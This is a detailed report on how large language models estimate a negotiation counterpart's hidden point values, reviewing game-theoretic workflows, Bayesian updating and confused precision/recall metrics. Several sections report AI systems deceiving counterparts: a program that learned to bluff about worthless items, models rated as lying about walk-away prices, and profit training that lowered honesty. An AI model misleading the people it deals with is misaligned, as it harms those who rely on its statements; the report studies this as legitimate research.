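# How well large language models infer a counterpart's hidden valuations in negotiation

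## What is hidden in a negotiation and what it means to estimate it

In a negotiation, parties with different interests look for terms that each prefers to walking away. Each party knows what the terms are worth to itself but has to guess what they are worth to the other party, its counterpart. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now negotiate in ordinary language. This report examines how well they guess a counterpart's valuations from its offers and what it says. On the evidence so far, their guesses are better than chance but far from exact, and are often of little use to them.

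*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had three models divide small sets of objects, with prompts that made each model track the values its counterpart might have. The models ruled out about 70% of the possibilities, and the true values remained in 80 to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Ruling out the same share at random would have kept the true values about 30% of the time. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 mostly newer models haggle over a price. To test how useful an estimate of the counterpart is, the study then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best one the evidence allowed. This closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of an ideal bargainer. Giving it the true information about the counterpart, which no real negotiator gets, closed the rest.

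### A game with secret point values

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced a game that much of this research uses. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and exchange messages to agree on how to divide all of it. Each player also sees how many points each kind of object is worth to them, but never sees the other player's values. A computer draws the values at random, with three constraints: the whole pool must be worth exactly 10 points to each player, every kind of object must be worth something to at least one of them, and some objects must be worth something to both. The last constraint means that the players cannot both score 10. After ten turns they may give up, which leaves both with 0.

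The secret list is the player's private valuation. It puts a price on any share of the pool:

value of a share = (books × value of a book) + (hats × value of a hat) + (balls × value of a ball)

The same formula applies to any set of items: U = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₖvₖ, where nⱼ is the number of items of kind j in the share and vⱼ is what one of them is worth to the player.

In one game that Lewis and colleagues print, a person and a program they had trained negotiated over how to divide three books, three hats and one ball. For the person, a book was worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 1, so the whole pool was worth 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. For the program, a book was worth 1, a hat 2 and the ball 1. Neither side knew the other's values, but each could narrow them down, because values are whole numbers that must add up to 10 over the pool. Only ten lists of values satisfy that rule for this set of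 objects, so a blind guess at the person's list would be right about one time in ten.

### Exact values, priorities and walk-away points

The hardest thing for an agent (a person or program that negotiates) to estimate is the counterpart's exact list of values, such as 2 points for a book, 1 for a hat and 1 for the ball. Talk is a poor source for it because people seldom mention numbers. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, distinguishes preferences that only rank outcomes from preferences that also express how strong each one is. Most of what negotiators say only ranks outcomes. Suppose the person in the game above had said, truthfully, "I'd rather have a book than a hat." Four of the ten lists fit that remark, and the ball's value in those four ranges from 1 point to 7.

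A more modest target is the priority order, the ranking of issues from most to least important. A job candidate, for example, may care most about salary, then holidays, then the starting date. This is the easiest hidden fact to learn from conversation, since people often state it outright. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) explain in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* that to propose a trade, an agent has to know one issue that matters more to itself than to its counterpart and another that matters more to the counterpart. It can then concede on the second in return for the first. They cite earlier work arguing that the ranking is typically enough to identify such issues. A ranking can miss some trades, though, such as when both parties put salary first but one cares about it far more than the other.

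Each party also has a reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept. In price bargaining this is the walk-away price, such as $90 for a seller who will not go lower. *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) calls the range between the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest the "zone of agreement". If the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest, no such zone exists and the right move is to leave. The walk-away price is hard to infer from talk because a party has a strong reason not to reveal it. If it did, its counterpart could hold out for exactly that price. Offers help only a little. A seller who asks $117 would presumably accept $117, so the seller's walk-away price is $117 or lower, but the offer doesn't show how much lower.

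In Deal or No Deal, each player's reservation value is nominally known to be 0, because everyone gets 0 if they fail to agree. But Lewis and colleagues found that human players often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a program that kept rephrasing the same demand, so their real threshold was evidently above 0.

### What an agent has to go on

The evidence about a counterpart's valuations consists of offers, rejections and statements, which can all appear in a single exchange. Hua and colleagues reproduce a negotiation in which Claude 3 Opus played both sides, Alice and Bob, over two books, three hats and two balls. Alice opened by asking for both books and two hats, which suggests that she cares less about the balls. Bob's rejection is vaguer evidence, because one hat and two balls may have been too little for him, or they may have been enough and he hoped for more.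 He also stated directly that the books were "not very valuable" to him.

Statements can be very informative when they are true. Alice then said that the balls had no value for her and that the hats were as valuable as the books. If she meant that one hat was worth as much as one book, Bob could have worked out her entire valuation, since the five hats and books would have to be worth 2 points each to total 10.

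She might have been lying. Negotiators could often both gain by sharing what they want, as Baarslag and colleagues note, but they hold back for fear that the other side will exploit the information, and some mislead. In another of the games from Lewis and colleagues, the program valued only the two hats, at 5 points each, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It began by offering the person the ball in return for everything else. Later it gave up the books as if this were a concession, kept the hats and scored a full 10, while the person got 6. Nobody had designed the program to bluff, but its training rewarded high scores, and feigning interest in worthless objects raised them. The person was not fully candid either, and replied that the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them.

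The program bluffed by making an offer. Offers can mislead just as talk can, because a program that demands books it does not value loses nothing whether the counterpart refuses or agrees. Hua and colleagues concede that their own estimation method, which assumes a rational counterpart that acts in a particular way, is open to this kind of deception.

### Fair deals and efficient deals

An agent needs some estimate of its counterpart's values even to tell whether a proposed deal is good. Researchers mostly judge deals by two standards. A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's share. It is Pareto-efficient if no other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The game with three books, three hats and a ball shows how a division can meet one standard but not the other.

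| Person gets | Program gets | Person's points | Program's points | Envy-free? | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 books | 3 hats, 1 ball | 6 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 books, 1 hat | 1 book, 2 hats, 1 ball | 5 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | No | Yes |

The first row is the deal the two players reached. In the second row, neither player envies the other, but both would gain a point if the person swapped the hat for the program's book. The third row is efficient only in the narrow sense that the program cannot gain anything unless the person loses something.

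Since the pool is worth 10 points to each side, a division in this game is envy-free whenever both players get at least 5 points by their own lists. Players can check their own score with simple arithmetic, but to check their counterpart's they need the counterpart's list or a decent guess at it. About 80% of the 5,808 human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected ended in agreement. About 77% of the agreed deals were Pareto-efficient; in the rest, at least one player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

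### Why the values are made up

Researchers assign negotiators artificial valuations, such as 2 points for a hat, so that they know the true values and can score a guess against them. Zhang and colleagues note that a computer can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but negotiation has no built-in test of that sort. They therefore simulate a counterpart whose walk-away price, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the model but visible to the evaluator. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) applies a stricter test to small language models, counting an estimate as correct only if it matches the counterpart's private preferences exactly.

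Without known values, it is easy to mistake pleasant conversation for understanding. *Mind or Message?* (2026) simulated 160 negotiations between language-model agents, with exact answers fixed in advance. The agents were fluent and cooperative and nearly always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together, a loss that nobody could have measured from the transcripts alone. This design also attracts researchers who study theory of mind, the capacity to represent what another party wants, knows or believes and to use this to predict or respond to that party.

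These games are convenient but somewhat artificial. A player of Deal or No Deal knows which issues are being negotiated and that the counterpart's values add up to 10, which is more than most people know when they negotiate over a house or a job. The scoring formula also values each object separately. As Baarslag and colleagues point out, a simple sum cannot represent cases where the value of one thing depends on another, such as a parking space that is worth paying for only if the flat comes with it. Accuracy is therefore probably lower outside these games than in them.

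### From offers to conversation

A survey by Baarslag and colleagues dates the first models for estimating a counterpart to around 1997, long before large language models. In a 1998 example by Zeng and Sycara, a buyer thinks a supplier's walk-away price is equally likely to be $100 or $90, and knows that suppliers usually ask about 17% more than their floor. When the supplier asks $117, the buyer's confidence in $100 rises to about 86% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. In their simulations, pairs of programs that learned this way reached more even bargains than pairs that did not, and needed an average of 24 proposals instead of 34. Ten years later, Hindriks and Tykhonov extended the approach to several issues at once, still using offers alone. In one test, their program scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its counterpart scored 0.76, compared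 with 0.64 and 0.56 when they replaced the program with a strategy that ignored the counterpart's preferences. They judged the method by the deals it reached and left for later the question of how closely the estimated preferences matched the real ones.

Inferring values from offers alone suits software, which can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute. Baarslag and colleagues observe that people may exchange as few as ten and make up for it by talking. The 2017 programs of Lewis and colleagues learned to talk from the human dialogues and planned ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue, but they never produced an explicit estimate of the other player's values that anyone could check. General language models can give one on request, without training on the game, and by 2024 Hua and colleagues were scoring estimates from Claude and GPT-4o in the same game of books, hats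 and balls. Older methods are still in use. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to turn remarks into evidence for a version of Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, assuming that the remarks are broadly truthful.

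## How offers and statements narrow down a hidden valuation

Hua and colleagues found that language models often depart from rational strategy when they play games without guidance. They therefore wrote a negotiation workflow for the game of books, hats and balls. This fixed series of prompts makes a model list the valuations its counterpart might have, revise its beliefs about them as the negotiation goes on, and consult those beliefs before each offer. The workflow relies on the same rule of probability as Zeng and Sycara's 1998 buyer, but it infers a list of values instead of a single price.

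### The workflow step by step

The agent starts by treating every valuation that gives the pool a total value of 10 as equally likely. If nine valuations fit, it gives each a probability of about 11%.

It then offers the division of the pool that is worth most to itself, choosing only from divisions that could be envy-free under the counterpart valuations it has not ruled out.

The rule leads to a greedy opening offer. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing two books, three hats and two balls, and Alice values each book and each hat at 2 points and the balls at nothing. Under the rule, she asks for all the books and hats, worth the full 10 points to her, and leaves Bob the two balls. Bob would find that fair only if each ball were worth at least 2.5 points to him. Alice has no evidence yet that the balls are worth less to him, so the rule allows the offer.

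If Bob accepts, the negotiation ends. If he rejects the offer, Alice treats the valuations that would have made it attractive to him as less likely and the others as more likely, then makes another offer.

### How a rejection changes the agent's beliefs

The agent revises its belief in each valuation v with this formula:

new belief in v = (1 − λ) × P(v) + λ × P(v | rejection)

P(v) is the agent's belief in v before the rejection, and P(v | rejection) is what Bayes' rule turns it into afterwards. The weight λ (lambda) sets how far the agent moves from the first to the second. At λ = 1 it adopts the Bayesian answer in full, and at λ = 0 it learns nothing. Bayes' rule supplies the second term:

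P(v | rejection) = P(rejection | v) × P(v) ÷ Σ [P(rejection | w) × P(w)]

P(rejection | v) is the chance that a counterpart with valuation v rejects the offer. The sum Σ runs over every valuation w in the candidate set, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

To use the formula, an agent needs some assumption about when its counterpart rejects offers. A simple one is that the chance of a rejection falls steadily as the offer improves:

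P(rejection | v) = 1 − v(s) ÷ 10

where s is the share on offer to the counterpart and v(s) is what that share is worth under valuation v. On this assumption, a counterpart always rejects a share worth nothing, rejects a share worth 5 points half the time, and never rejects a share worth all 10. The assumption is reasonable for a counterpart who wants points and nothing else.

If λ is below 1, no valuation's probability drops to zero. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a rejection is incompatible with one of the nine valuations. Bayes' rule gives that valuation a probability of 0, but the agent keeps half of its old belief, so the probability falls from 11.1% to 5.6%. A second such rejection lowers it to 2.8%, and a third to 1.4%.

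Hua and colleagues cite an economics paper for this formula, *Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2018), which presents it as an example of a flawed rule. Unless λ is exactly 1, the agent's final belief depends on how it divides up the evidence. An agent that processes the two rejections one after the other ends at 2.8%, as above. An agent that processes the same two rejections together applies the formula only once and ends at 5.6%. Cripps calls an agent with λ below 1 conservative, since it gives new evidence less weight than Bayes' rule would.

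The offer rule also has a problem if no valuation's probability ever reaches zero. The rule counts a division as possibly fair if any remaining valuation would make it fair, so Alice never has a reason to lower her demand. To avoid this, she has to rule out valuations once they become unlikely enough.

### What the model has to judge for itself

In practice, the language model has to decide which valuations to drop. It also has to interpret remarks, because the formula has a term for rejections but none for a statement about how much someone likes hats. A prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the offer rule, either. In the dialogue that Hua and colleagues print, Alice opened by asking for both books and only two hats. That was worth 8 points to her under the valuation she later described, but under the rule she would have asked for 10.

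According to *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models do not reliably update their beliefs about hidden information as answers come in, or reliably choose the most informative question. In one of its tasks, an agent must work out which logic gates a circuit contains. The best language model with a comparable reported result got 39.8% of circuits right, while a model trained to imitate an explicit Bayesian reasoner got 97.4%. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) instead has the language model judge only how well the conversation fits each possibility, and uses Bayes' rule to update the beliefs.

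### Nine valuations and one rejection

The printed dialogue is short enough to work through by hand. Hua and colleagues do not state what each move rules out, so the inferences below are a reconstruction.

Bob's valuation (b, h, l) gives the points that one book, one hat and one ball are worth to him. With two books, three hats and two balls in the pool, these values must satisfy 2b + 3h + 2l = 10. The books and balls always contribute an even number of points, so the three hats must as well. A hat is therefore worth 0 or 2 points, since at 4 points each the hats alone would be worth 12. If a hat is worth 0, the book and ball values add up to 5, which is possible in six ways. If a hat is worth 2, they add up to 2, which is possible in three ways, for a total of nine candidate valuations.

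Alice's first offer would have left Bob one hat and both balls. For each candidate valuation, the table shows what that share is worth to Bob, how likely he would be to reject it under the simple rule above with λ = 1, and the probability Alice should assign to that valuation after he rejects it. She started at 11.1% for each.

| Bob's valuation (book, hat, ball) | Worth of the offer to Bob | Chance that he rejects it | Alice's belief after the rejection |
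|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| (4, 0, 1) | 2 | 80% | 16.7% |
| (3, 0, 2) | 4 | 60% | 12.5% |
| (2, 0, 3) | 6 | 40% | 8.3% |
| (1, 0, 4) | 8 | 20% | 4.2% |
| (0, 0, 5) | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 80% | 16.7% |
| (1, 2, 1) | 4 | 60% | 12.5% |
| (0, 2, 2) | 6 | 40% | 8.3% |

Bob's rejection rules out only (0, 0, 5), because with that valuation he would have been turning down everything he wanted. Under any other valuation, he might have hoped for more. Eight candidates remain, and the most likely is now (5, 0, 0), in which Bob values only the books. This is a sensible guess because Alice had asked for both books and Bob refused.

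It is also the opposite of what Bob went on to tell her.

### What the remarks add

Bob said that the books mattered little to him, and that the balls were worth something but less than the hats. If a ball is worth less than a hat, a hat cannot be worth 0, which leaves (2, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2). Alice can rule out (0, 2, 2), where a ball is worth as much as a hat, and (2, 2, 0), where a ball is worth nothing. Only (1, 2, 1) fits. The rejection alone had raised her belief in that valuation from 11.1% to 12.5%.

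The two statements about the balls are enough to determine the counterpart's valuation, so the remark about the books is unnecessary. That remark is vague, although it sounds the most informative.

Alice said the balls were worthless and the hats were as valuable as the books, which leaves only (2, 2, 0). She must have been comparing a single hat with a single book. If the three hats together were worth as much as the two books together, each group would be worth 5 points and a single book 2.5, but the game only allows whole numbers.

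In games this small, the rule that whole-number values must add up to 10 leaves only nine possibilities before anyone has spoken. A couple of plain, candid comparisons from the counterpart then reduce the nine to one. The Bayesian part of the workflow adds very little.

If the same seven objects were worth 100 points in total instead of 10, 459 valuations would fit, and Bob's two statements about the balls would still leave 157 of them. Alice's remarks would still identify hers exactly, at 20 points for a book and 20 for a hat, because she stated an equality, while Bob stated only a ranking, which is closer to how most people talk.

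### If the counterpart says nothing

If Bob had rejected the offer without saying anything, Alice would be left with eight candidate valuations and would consider several of them almost equally likely.

Alice could do better by applying the constraints that Lewis and colleagues put on the values in the original game. The balls are worth nothing to Alice, so they must be worth something to Bob, which excludes (5, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). There must also be at least one kind of object that both players value, which excludes (0, 0, 5). These constraints would have cut the nine candidates to six before Alice made an offer. Bob's rejection would then have removed none, because the only candidate it can exclude was already gone.

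To learn more when Bob makes no remarks, Alice has to assume more about how he behaves. She might suppose that he accepts any share worth at least half the pool to him. His rejection then means that one hat and two balls are worth less than 5 points to him, which cuts the six candidates to three: (4, 0, 1), (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 1). In his counter-offer, Bob proposed to keep all three hats and give Alice the books and the balls. If he would never propose a division in which he envied her share, the three hats together must be worth at least 5 points to him, so each hat is worth 2. That leaves only (1, 2, 1), the same valuation she could infer from his remarks.

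Offers alone can therefore be enough, at least in a game with nine candidate valuations. But each inference then depends on a guess about how Bob negotiates. Alice will misread his rejection if he turned down 6 points in the hope of getting 8, and she will misread his counter-offer if he opened with a demand he didn't mean. She also can't assume that Bob follows the workflow's rule for choosing offers, which is to ask for as much as could possibly be fair. No valuation in the table would lead a negotiator following that rule to ask for three hats and nothing else, as Bob did, so the assumption would rule out every candidate, including the true one.

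Talk seems to matter less when the two sides are haggling over one price. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over cheap groceries, with each side naming a price and writing a message in every round. In some games, one side knew both walk-away prices and the other knew only its own. The less informed side tended to get the better deal. For GPT-5.2, removing the messages cut the less informed buyer's advantage by about half but hardly changed the less informed seller's. The study measured deals, not beliefs, so this is only indirect evidence about what the models inferred. The result is plausible, though, because a price offer is on the same scale as the hidden walk-away price, unlike a demand for three hats.

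### If the counterpart lies

Alice's inferences from Bob's remarks hold only if the remarks are true. Suppose he had falsely told her that the balls were worthless to him and that he valued a book as much as a hat. Only one candidate, (2, 2, 0), would fit these claims, and Alice could be as sure of it as she was of the right answer. She would conclude that Bob needed three of the five books and hats to be treated fairly, although two hats and two balls would be enough.

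The rules of the original game would expose this lie, since the balls cannot be worthless to both players. But only three of the eight false valuations that Bob could claim would fail this check.

Alice could protect herself by trusting Bob a little less, but she would then learn much less from what he says. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a "naïve" listener who takes each stated fact to be true with a fixed, high probability. Alice might start with nine equally likely candidates and treat Bob's actual remarks as a single claim that his valuation is (1, 2, 1). If she thinks such a claim is 99% reliable, her belief in (1, 2, 1) rises to about 93%. If she thinks it is 90% reliable, her belief rises to only 53%, because the claim would be false under eight of the nine candidates.

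Lewis and colleagues observed that the people whose dialogues they collected were generally honest. The evidence gives a negotiator less reason to trust what language models say, though it depends on the measure. Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all fairly old by now, on four tasks that included Deal or No Deal. Their main score measured how far a listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. When the models had no instruction to deceive, this score was lowest in Deal or No Deal, which the researchers attributed to most models being bad at the game and simply giving literal answers. On a cruder measure, the share of remarks that a judge model called deceptive, the same game scored highest, at about 40%. Telling the models to deceive raised the belief score by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and one of the Llama models. Telling them to get as many points as possible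 lowered the belief score.

Newer models mislead without being told to, at least over prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had another model rate how truthful each was about its own walk-away price. On their scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information, and 4 is fully helpful. Models that knew both prices averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one game, Opus 4.7, as the seller, claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one for a product that cost only a few dollars. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, because a second judge model found outright lies more often than the first, and a human checked only 20 negotiations. But both judges rated all five models well toward the dishonest end of the scale.

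Models that knew less than their counterpart were only somewhat wary of its claims. They averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale for trust, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get the best price it could, without rewarding lying itself. After this training, its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when it was the buyer and by as much as 0.72 when it was the seller.

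Hua and colleagues leave deception to future work. Their formula has no term for honesty, but a deceiver can still defeat it by rejecting offers he actually wants. Each such rejection makes Alice slightly more confident in valuations that aren't his.

### If the counterpart rejects good offers

Some people reject good offers without intending to deceive. When the most aggressive program built by Lewis and colleagues negotiated with people, 57% of the negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 80% when people negotiated with each other. Alice's formula would treat such refusals as evidence of how much the person values the books and hats.

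With λ = 1, a single irrational rejection can permanently rule out the true valuation. Suppose that Bob's true valuation were (0, 0, 5), and that he turned down Alice's first offer, which gave him everything he wanted, because he found her pushy. Her belief in the truth would fall to zero and stay there, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the new evidence. Even if Bob then told her that he only wanted the balls, she would have to disregard it. With λ = 0.5, she would still give the truth a probability of 5.6%, and his remark could raise it. This is probably the best argument for a λ below 1, despite the flaw that Cripps points out. The agent learns more slowly from a rational counterpart, but it can recover from a mistake about an irrational one.

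The problem would remain if the counterpart were a language model, because Hua and colleagues found that models often depart from rational play. Acceptances can be as misleading as rejections. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, a seller trained for profit faced an untrained copy of the same model as the buyer, and the average price was above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. Anyone who assumed that buyers never agree to a loss would have overestimated that buyer's walk-away price.

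## What the reported precision and recall of Claude and GPT-4o measure

Dishonest and erratic counterparts were probably a smaller problem in the test that Hua and colleagues ran in 2024, because both sides of every negotiation were the same model following the same workflow. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which their makers have since replaced. The researchers recorded which valuations each side still considered possible for its counterpart and checked whether the true one was among them. They reported three scores, "precision", "recall" and "reduction percentage". The first two are easy to misread because what they call precision is normally called recall, and vice versa.

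### How the researchers chose the games

The games came from the part of the Deal or No Deal data that Lewis and colleagues set aside for testing, which contains 526 human dialogues. To save money, Hua and colleagues used only the 50 most difficult. They measured difficulty by how close the two players' values were:

distance = |difference in book value| + |difference in hat value| + |difference in ball value|

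In the game between Alice and Bob, a book, a hat and a ball were worth 2, 2 and 0 points to Alice and 1, 2 and 1 to Bob, so the distance was 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A game like this is hard because both players want much the same things. In the human dialogues, people reached agreement in only 54% of the games with a distance of 2 or less, compared with 74% of those with a distance of 11 or less. They reached an envy-free division in 31% of the first group and 68% of the second. Six of the 50 chosen games had no possible envy-free division, which left 44.

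Deals are hard to strike in these games, but the counterpart's values are not obviously harder to guess, and in one respect they may be easier.

The researchers scored estimates only when both sides used the workflow. They also ran the three models without it, along with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In those games the models weren't asked to list candidate valuations, so there were no lists to score, and the researchers reported only how the negotiations ended. They never ran o1 with the workflow, partly because it was too expensive and partly because it had done poorly with outside workflows in early trials. The scores therefore don't show how well any of these models can estimate a counterpart's values unaided, and there are none for o1. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) later came closer to testing unaided estimation by asking models directly for a counterpart's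 hidden weights and showing them only its past offers.

### Two names that changed places

All three scores depend on the candidate set, the valuations to which an agent still gives a probability above zero. For a single estimate, Hua and colleagues define them as follows:

"precision" = 1 if the candidate set contains the true valuation, and 0 if it doesn't

"recall" = 1 ÷ (size of the candidate set) if the set contains the true valuation, and 0 if it doesn't

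"reduction percentage" = 1 − (size of the candidate set ÷ size of the starting set)

Suppose Alice starts with nine possible valuations for Bob and narrows them to three. If Bob's actual valuation is among the three, her "precision" is 1, her "recall" is 0.33 and her reduction is 67%. If it isn't, her "precision" and "recall" are both 0, but her reduction is still 67%.

In ordinary usage, the first two names would be swapped. For a search engine, precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the results. Alice's candidate set is like a list of search results in which only one item can be relevant. If that item is among her three, her precision in the ordinary sense is 1/3 and her recall is 1. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) uses the names this way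 for programs that answer with a set of possibilities instead of just one.

When Hua and colleagues discuss their results, they return to the ordinary meanings of precision and recall, writing that high recall shows that the true valuation stays under consideration and that higher precision means a smaller set. Both remarks contradict their own formulas. Their results do follow the formulas, as Sonnet's "precision" of 0.9545 shows. If that were an average of 1 ÷ the size of the candidate set, nearly every set would have to contain a single valuation, which is impossible when the model had ruled out only about 70% of the possibilities.

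Plainer names avoid the confusion. Coverage is whether the candidate set contains the true valuation, which the 2024 study calls "precision". Narrowness is one divided by the size of the set if it contains the truth and zero if it doesn't, which the study calls "recall". With these names, the averages over the 44 games were:

| Score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
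| Coverage | 0.9545 | 0.9545 | 0.7954 |
| Narrowness | 0.3766 | 0.3515 | 0.2737 |
| Reduction | 0.7033 | 0.6980 | 0.6947 |

Sonnet and GPT-4o left out the true valuation in about one case in 22, and Opus did so in about one in five. Even a successful estimate usually included several other candidates. These results contradict the way Hua and colleagues introduce them, which is by saying that the three models' estimates were exactly the same and that the workflow "can always compute the correct valuation".

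### What an agent would score without listening

To interpret any of these numbers, one needs to know what an agent could score while ignoring its counterpart. The game between Alice and Bob, which starts with nine possible valuations, is a convenient example for calculating that baseline.

An agent that rules out nothing has perfect coverage, because the truth is certainly among the nine. Its narrowness is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. An agent that picks one valuation at random is right one time in nine. It then scores 1 for narrowness, and the rest of the time it scores 0, so its average is also 0.11. The same holds for a random set of any size. If the agent keeps k of the nine valuations, the set contains the truth with probability k ÷ 9 and scores 1 ÷ k when it does:

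average narrowness of a blind guess = (k ÷ 9) × (1 ÷ k) = 1 ÷ 9

| Agent | Coverage | Narrowness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all nine | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Keeps six at random | 0.67 | 0.11 | 33% |
| Keeps three at random | 0.33 | 0.11 | 67% |
| Keeps one at random | 0.11 | 0.11 | 89% |

Coverage and reduction are therefore informative only together. An agent can get perfect coverage by keeping every valuation, or high reduction by discarding valuations at random. An agent that discarded 70% of the valuations at random would keep the true one in roughly 26 of 88 estimates, while Sonnet and GPT-4o kept it in 84.

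Narrowness is harder to inflate, because making more blind guesses doesn't change its average. Sonnet's 0.38 is about 3.4 times the blind score for nine candidates, GPT-4o's score is 3.2 times and Opus's is 2.5 times. The real advantage is probably bigger, because nine is the fewest candidates a game can have. With five to seven objects of three kinds, the number of whole-number valuations worth 10 points in total ranges from nine, in Alice and Bob's game, to 26, for a pool of one book, one hat and three balls. A blind agent would average only 0.04 with that pool. The models did much better than chance, which suggests they learned something about their counterparts.

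However, an agent can beat chance without paying attention to the other side. Lewis and colleagues' constraints on the values, such as the rule that no object is worthless to both players, cut Alice's nine candidates to six before anyone speaks. An agent that applied these constraints and ignored Bob would have a coverage of 1 and a narrowness of 0.17.

The choice of games allows an even better shortcut, which is to assume that the other side's values are close to one's own. Of the human dialogues, 57 have a distance of 4 or less, so the 50 hardest must all fall within that limit. Only three of Alice's nine candidates are that close to her own values, and Bob's is one of them. By keeping just those three, Alice could have reached a coverage of 1, a narrowness of 0.33 and a reduction of 67% in this game before Bob said anything. Those scores are close to Sonnet's averages. Hua and colleagues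 didn't tell the models how the games had been picked, and there is no evidence that the models took this shortcut. But they report no comparison that would rule it out, and a test on games where the two sides want different things would have been more convincing.

### How much a vague answer should cost

The narrowness score existed before 2024. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) discusses it under the name "discounted accuracy" and illustrates its main weakness with two imaginary doctors. One tosses a coin to decide whether each patient is healthy or ill, and the other always answers that the patient could be either. Both score 0.5 on average, even though the first misdiagnoses about half the patients and the second misdiagnoses none.

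Alice faces the same choice with nine valuations. If she picks one at random, she gets a full point one time in nine and nothing otherwise, while keeping all nine gets her 0.11 every time. The averages are equal, but the two strategies would lead to very different negotiations. If Alice is wrongly certain that Bob wants only the books, she will base her offers on that mistake, but if she knows she is unsure, she can ask him what he wants.

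Mortier and colleagues object more strongly that an agent maximizing this score never has a reason to name more than one candidate. In their example, a problem has a hundred candidate answers, of which ten are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Listing all ten earns an expected score of 0.1, the same as naming one of them at random, even though it would seem to be the best response. They conclude that a useful score has to penalize larger sets less steeply.

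Corani and Antonucci do this by giving more credit to hedged answers that include the correct option. An answer that lists two options, one of them correct, scores 0.65 instead of 0.5 on the stricter of their two scales and 0.8 on the more lenient one. On the stricter scale, keeping all nine of Alice's candidates scores 0.17, while guessing one at random averages 0.11. No single amount of credit suits every user, so *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes procedures for finding out what a given user needs. A negotiator with several rounds left can tolerate a longer list of candidates than one about to make a final offer.

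The three scores also don't depend on how likely the agent thinks each remaining candidate is. Suppose two agents each keep three valuations, including the true one. The first gives the true valuation a probability of 90% and the second gives it 1%, but both score 1 for coverage and 0.33 for narrowness. A common alternative is the Brier loss, which Corani and Antonucci use for programs that give a single answer. In their version, it is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the program gave to the right answer, so lower is better. The first agent's loss would be 0.01 and the second's 0.98. This difference matters because the workflow's whole purpose is to maintain probabilities, yet an agent that weighs the evidence well can get the same three scores as one that weighs it badly, if both rule out the same valuations.

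That cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, because the formula leaves it to the model. A model that rules out candidates more readily will produce smaller sets and exclude the true valuations more often, even if it interprets the conversation equally well.

### Why 2.66 is not the average number of candidates

To show how narrow Sonnet's candidate sets were, Hua and colleagues divide 1 by 0.3766 and conclude that the sets contained only about 2.66 valuations on average. This would be correct if every set had contained the true valuation and all the sets had been the same size.

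Misses make the figure too high. Suppose an agent makes two estimates with two candidates each, and only one estimate includes the truth. The scores are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so the figure is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, even though each estimate had only two candidates.

Dividing 1 by the average precision underestimates the average set size when the sets differ in size. Suppose two sets both contain the truth, but one has a single candidate and the other has nine. Their precision scores are 1 and 0.11, which average 0.56, and 1 ÷ 0.56 is 1.8. The actual average is 5 candidates per set.

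Dividing narrowness by coverage removes the first distortion, because it leaves out the estimates that scored zero for missing the truth:

typical set size when the truth is included = coverage ÷ narrowness

Dividing recall by precision gives about 2.5 candidates per set for Sonnet (0.9545 ÷ 0.3766), 2.7 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for Opus. These are not ordinary averages, because small sets carry more weight than large ones, but they separate the effect of misses from the effect of large sets.

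The reduction score gives some idea of the ordinary average set size. Sonnet kept 29.67% of the starting valuations on average, and no game starts with fewer than nine, so its sets must have contained at least 2.67 candidates on average. The average would be that low only if all 44 games started with exactly nine. A pool of one book, two hats and three balls allows 14 valuations, and keeping the same share of those would leave about four. Hua and colleagues are therefore a little optimistic when they say in their summary that the models narrowed the possibilities to "as few as 2 or 3 options". Some sets were surely that small, but the average was probably larger.

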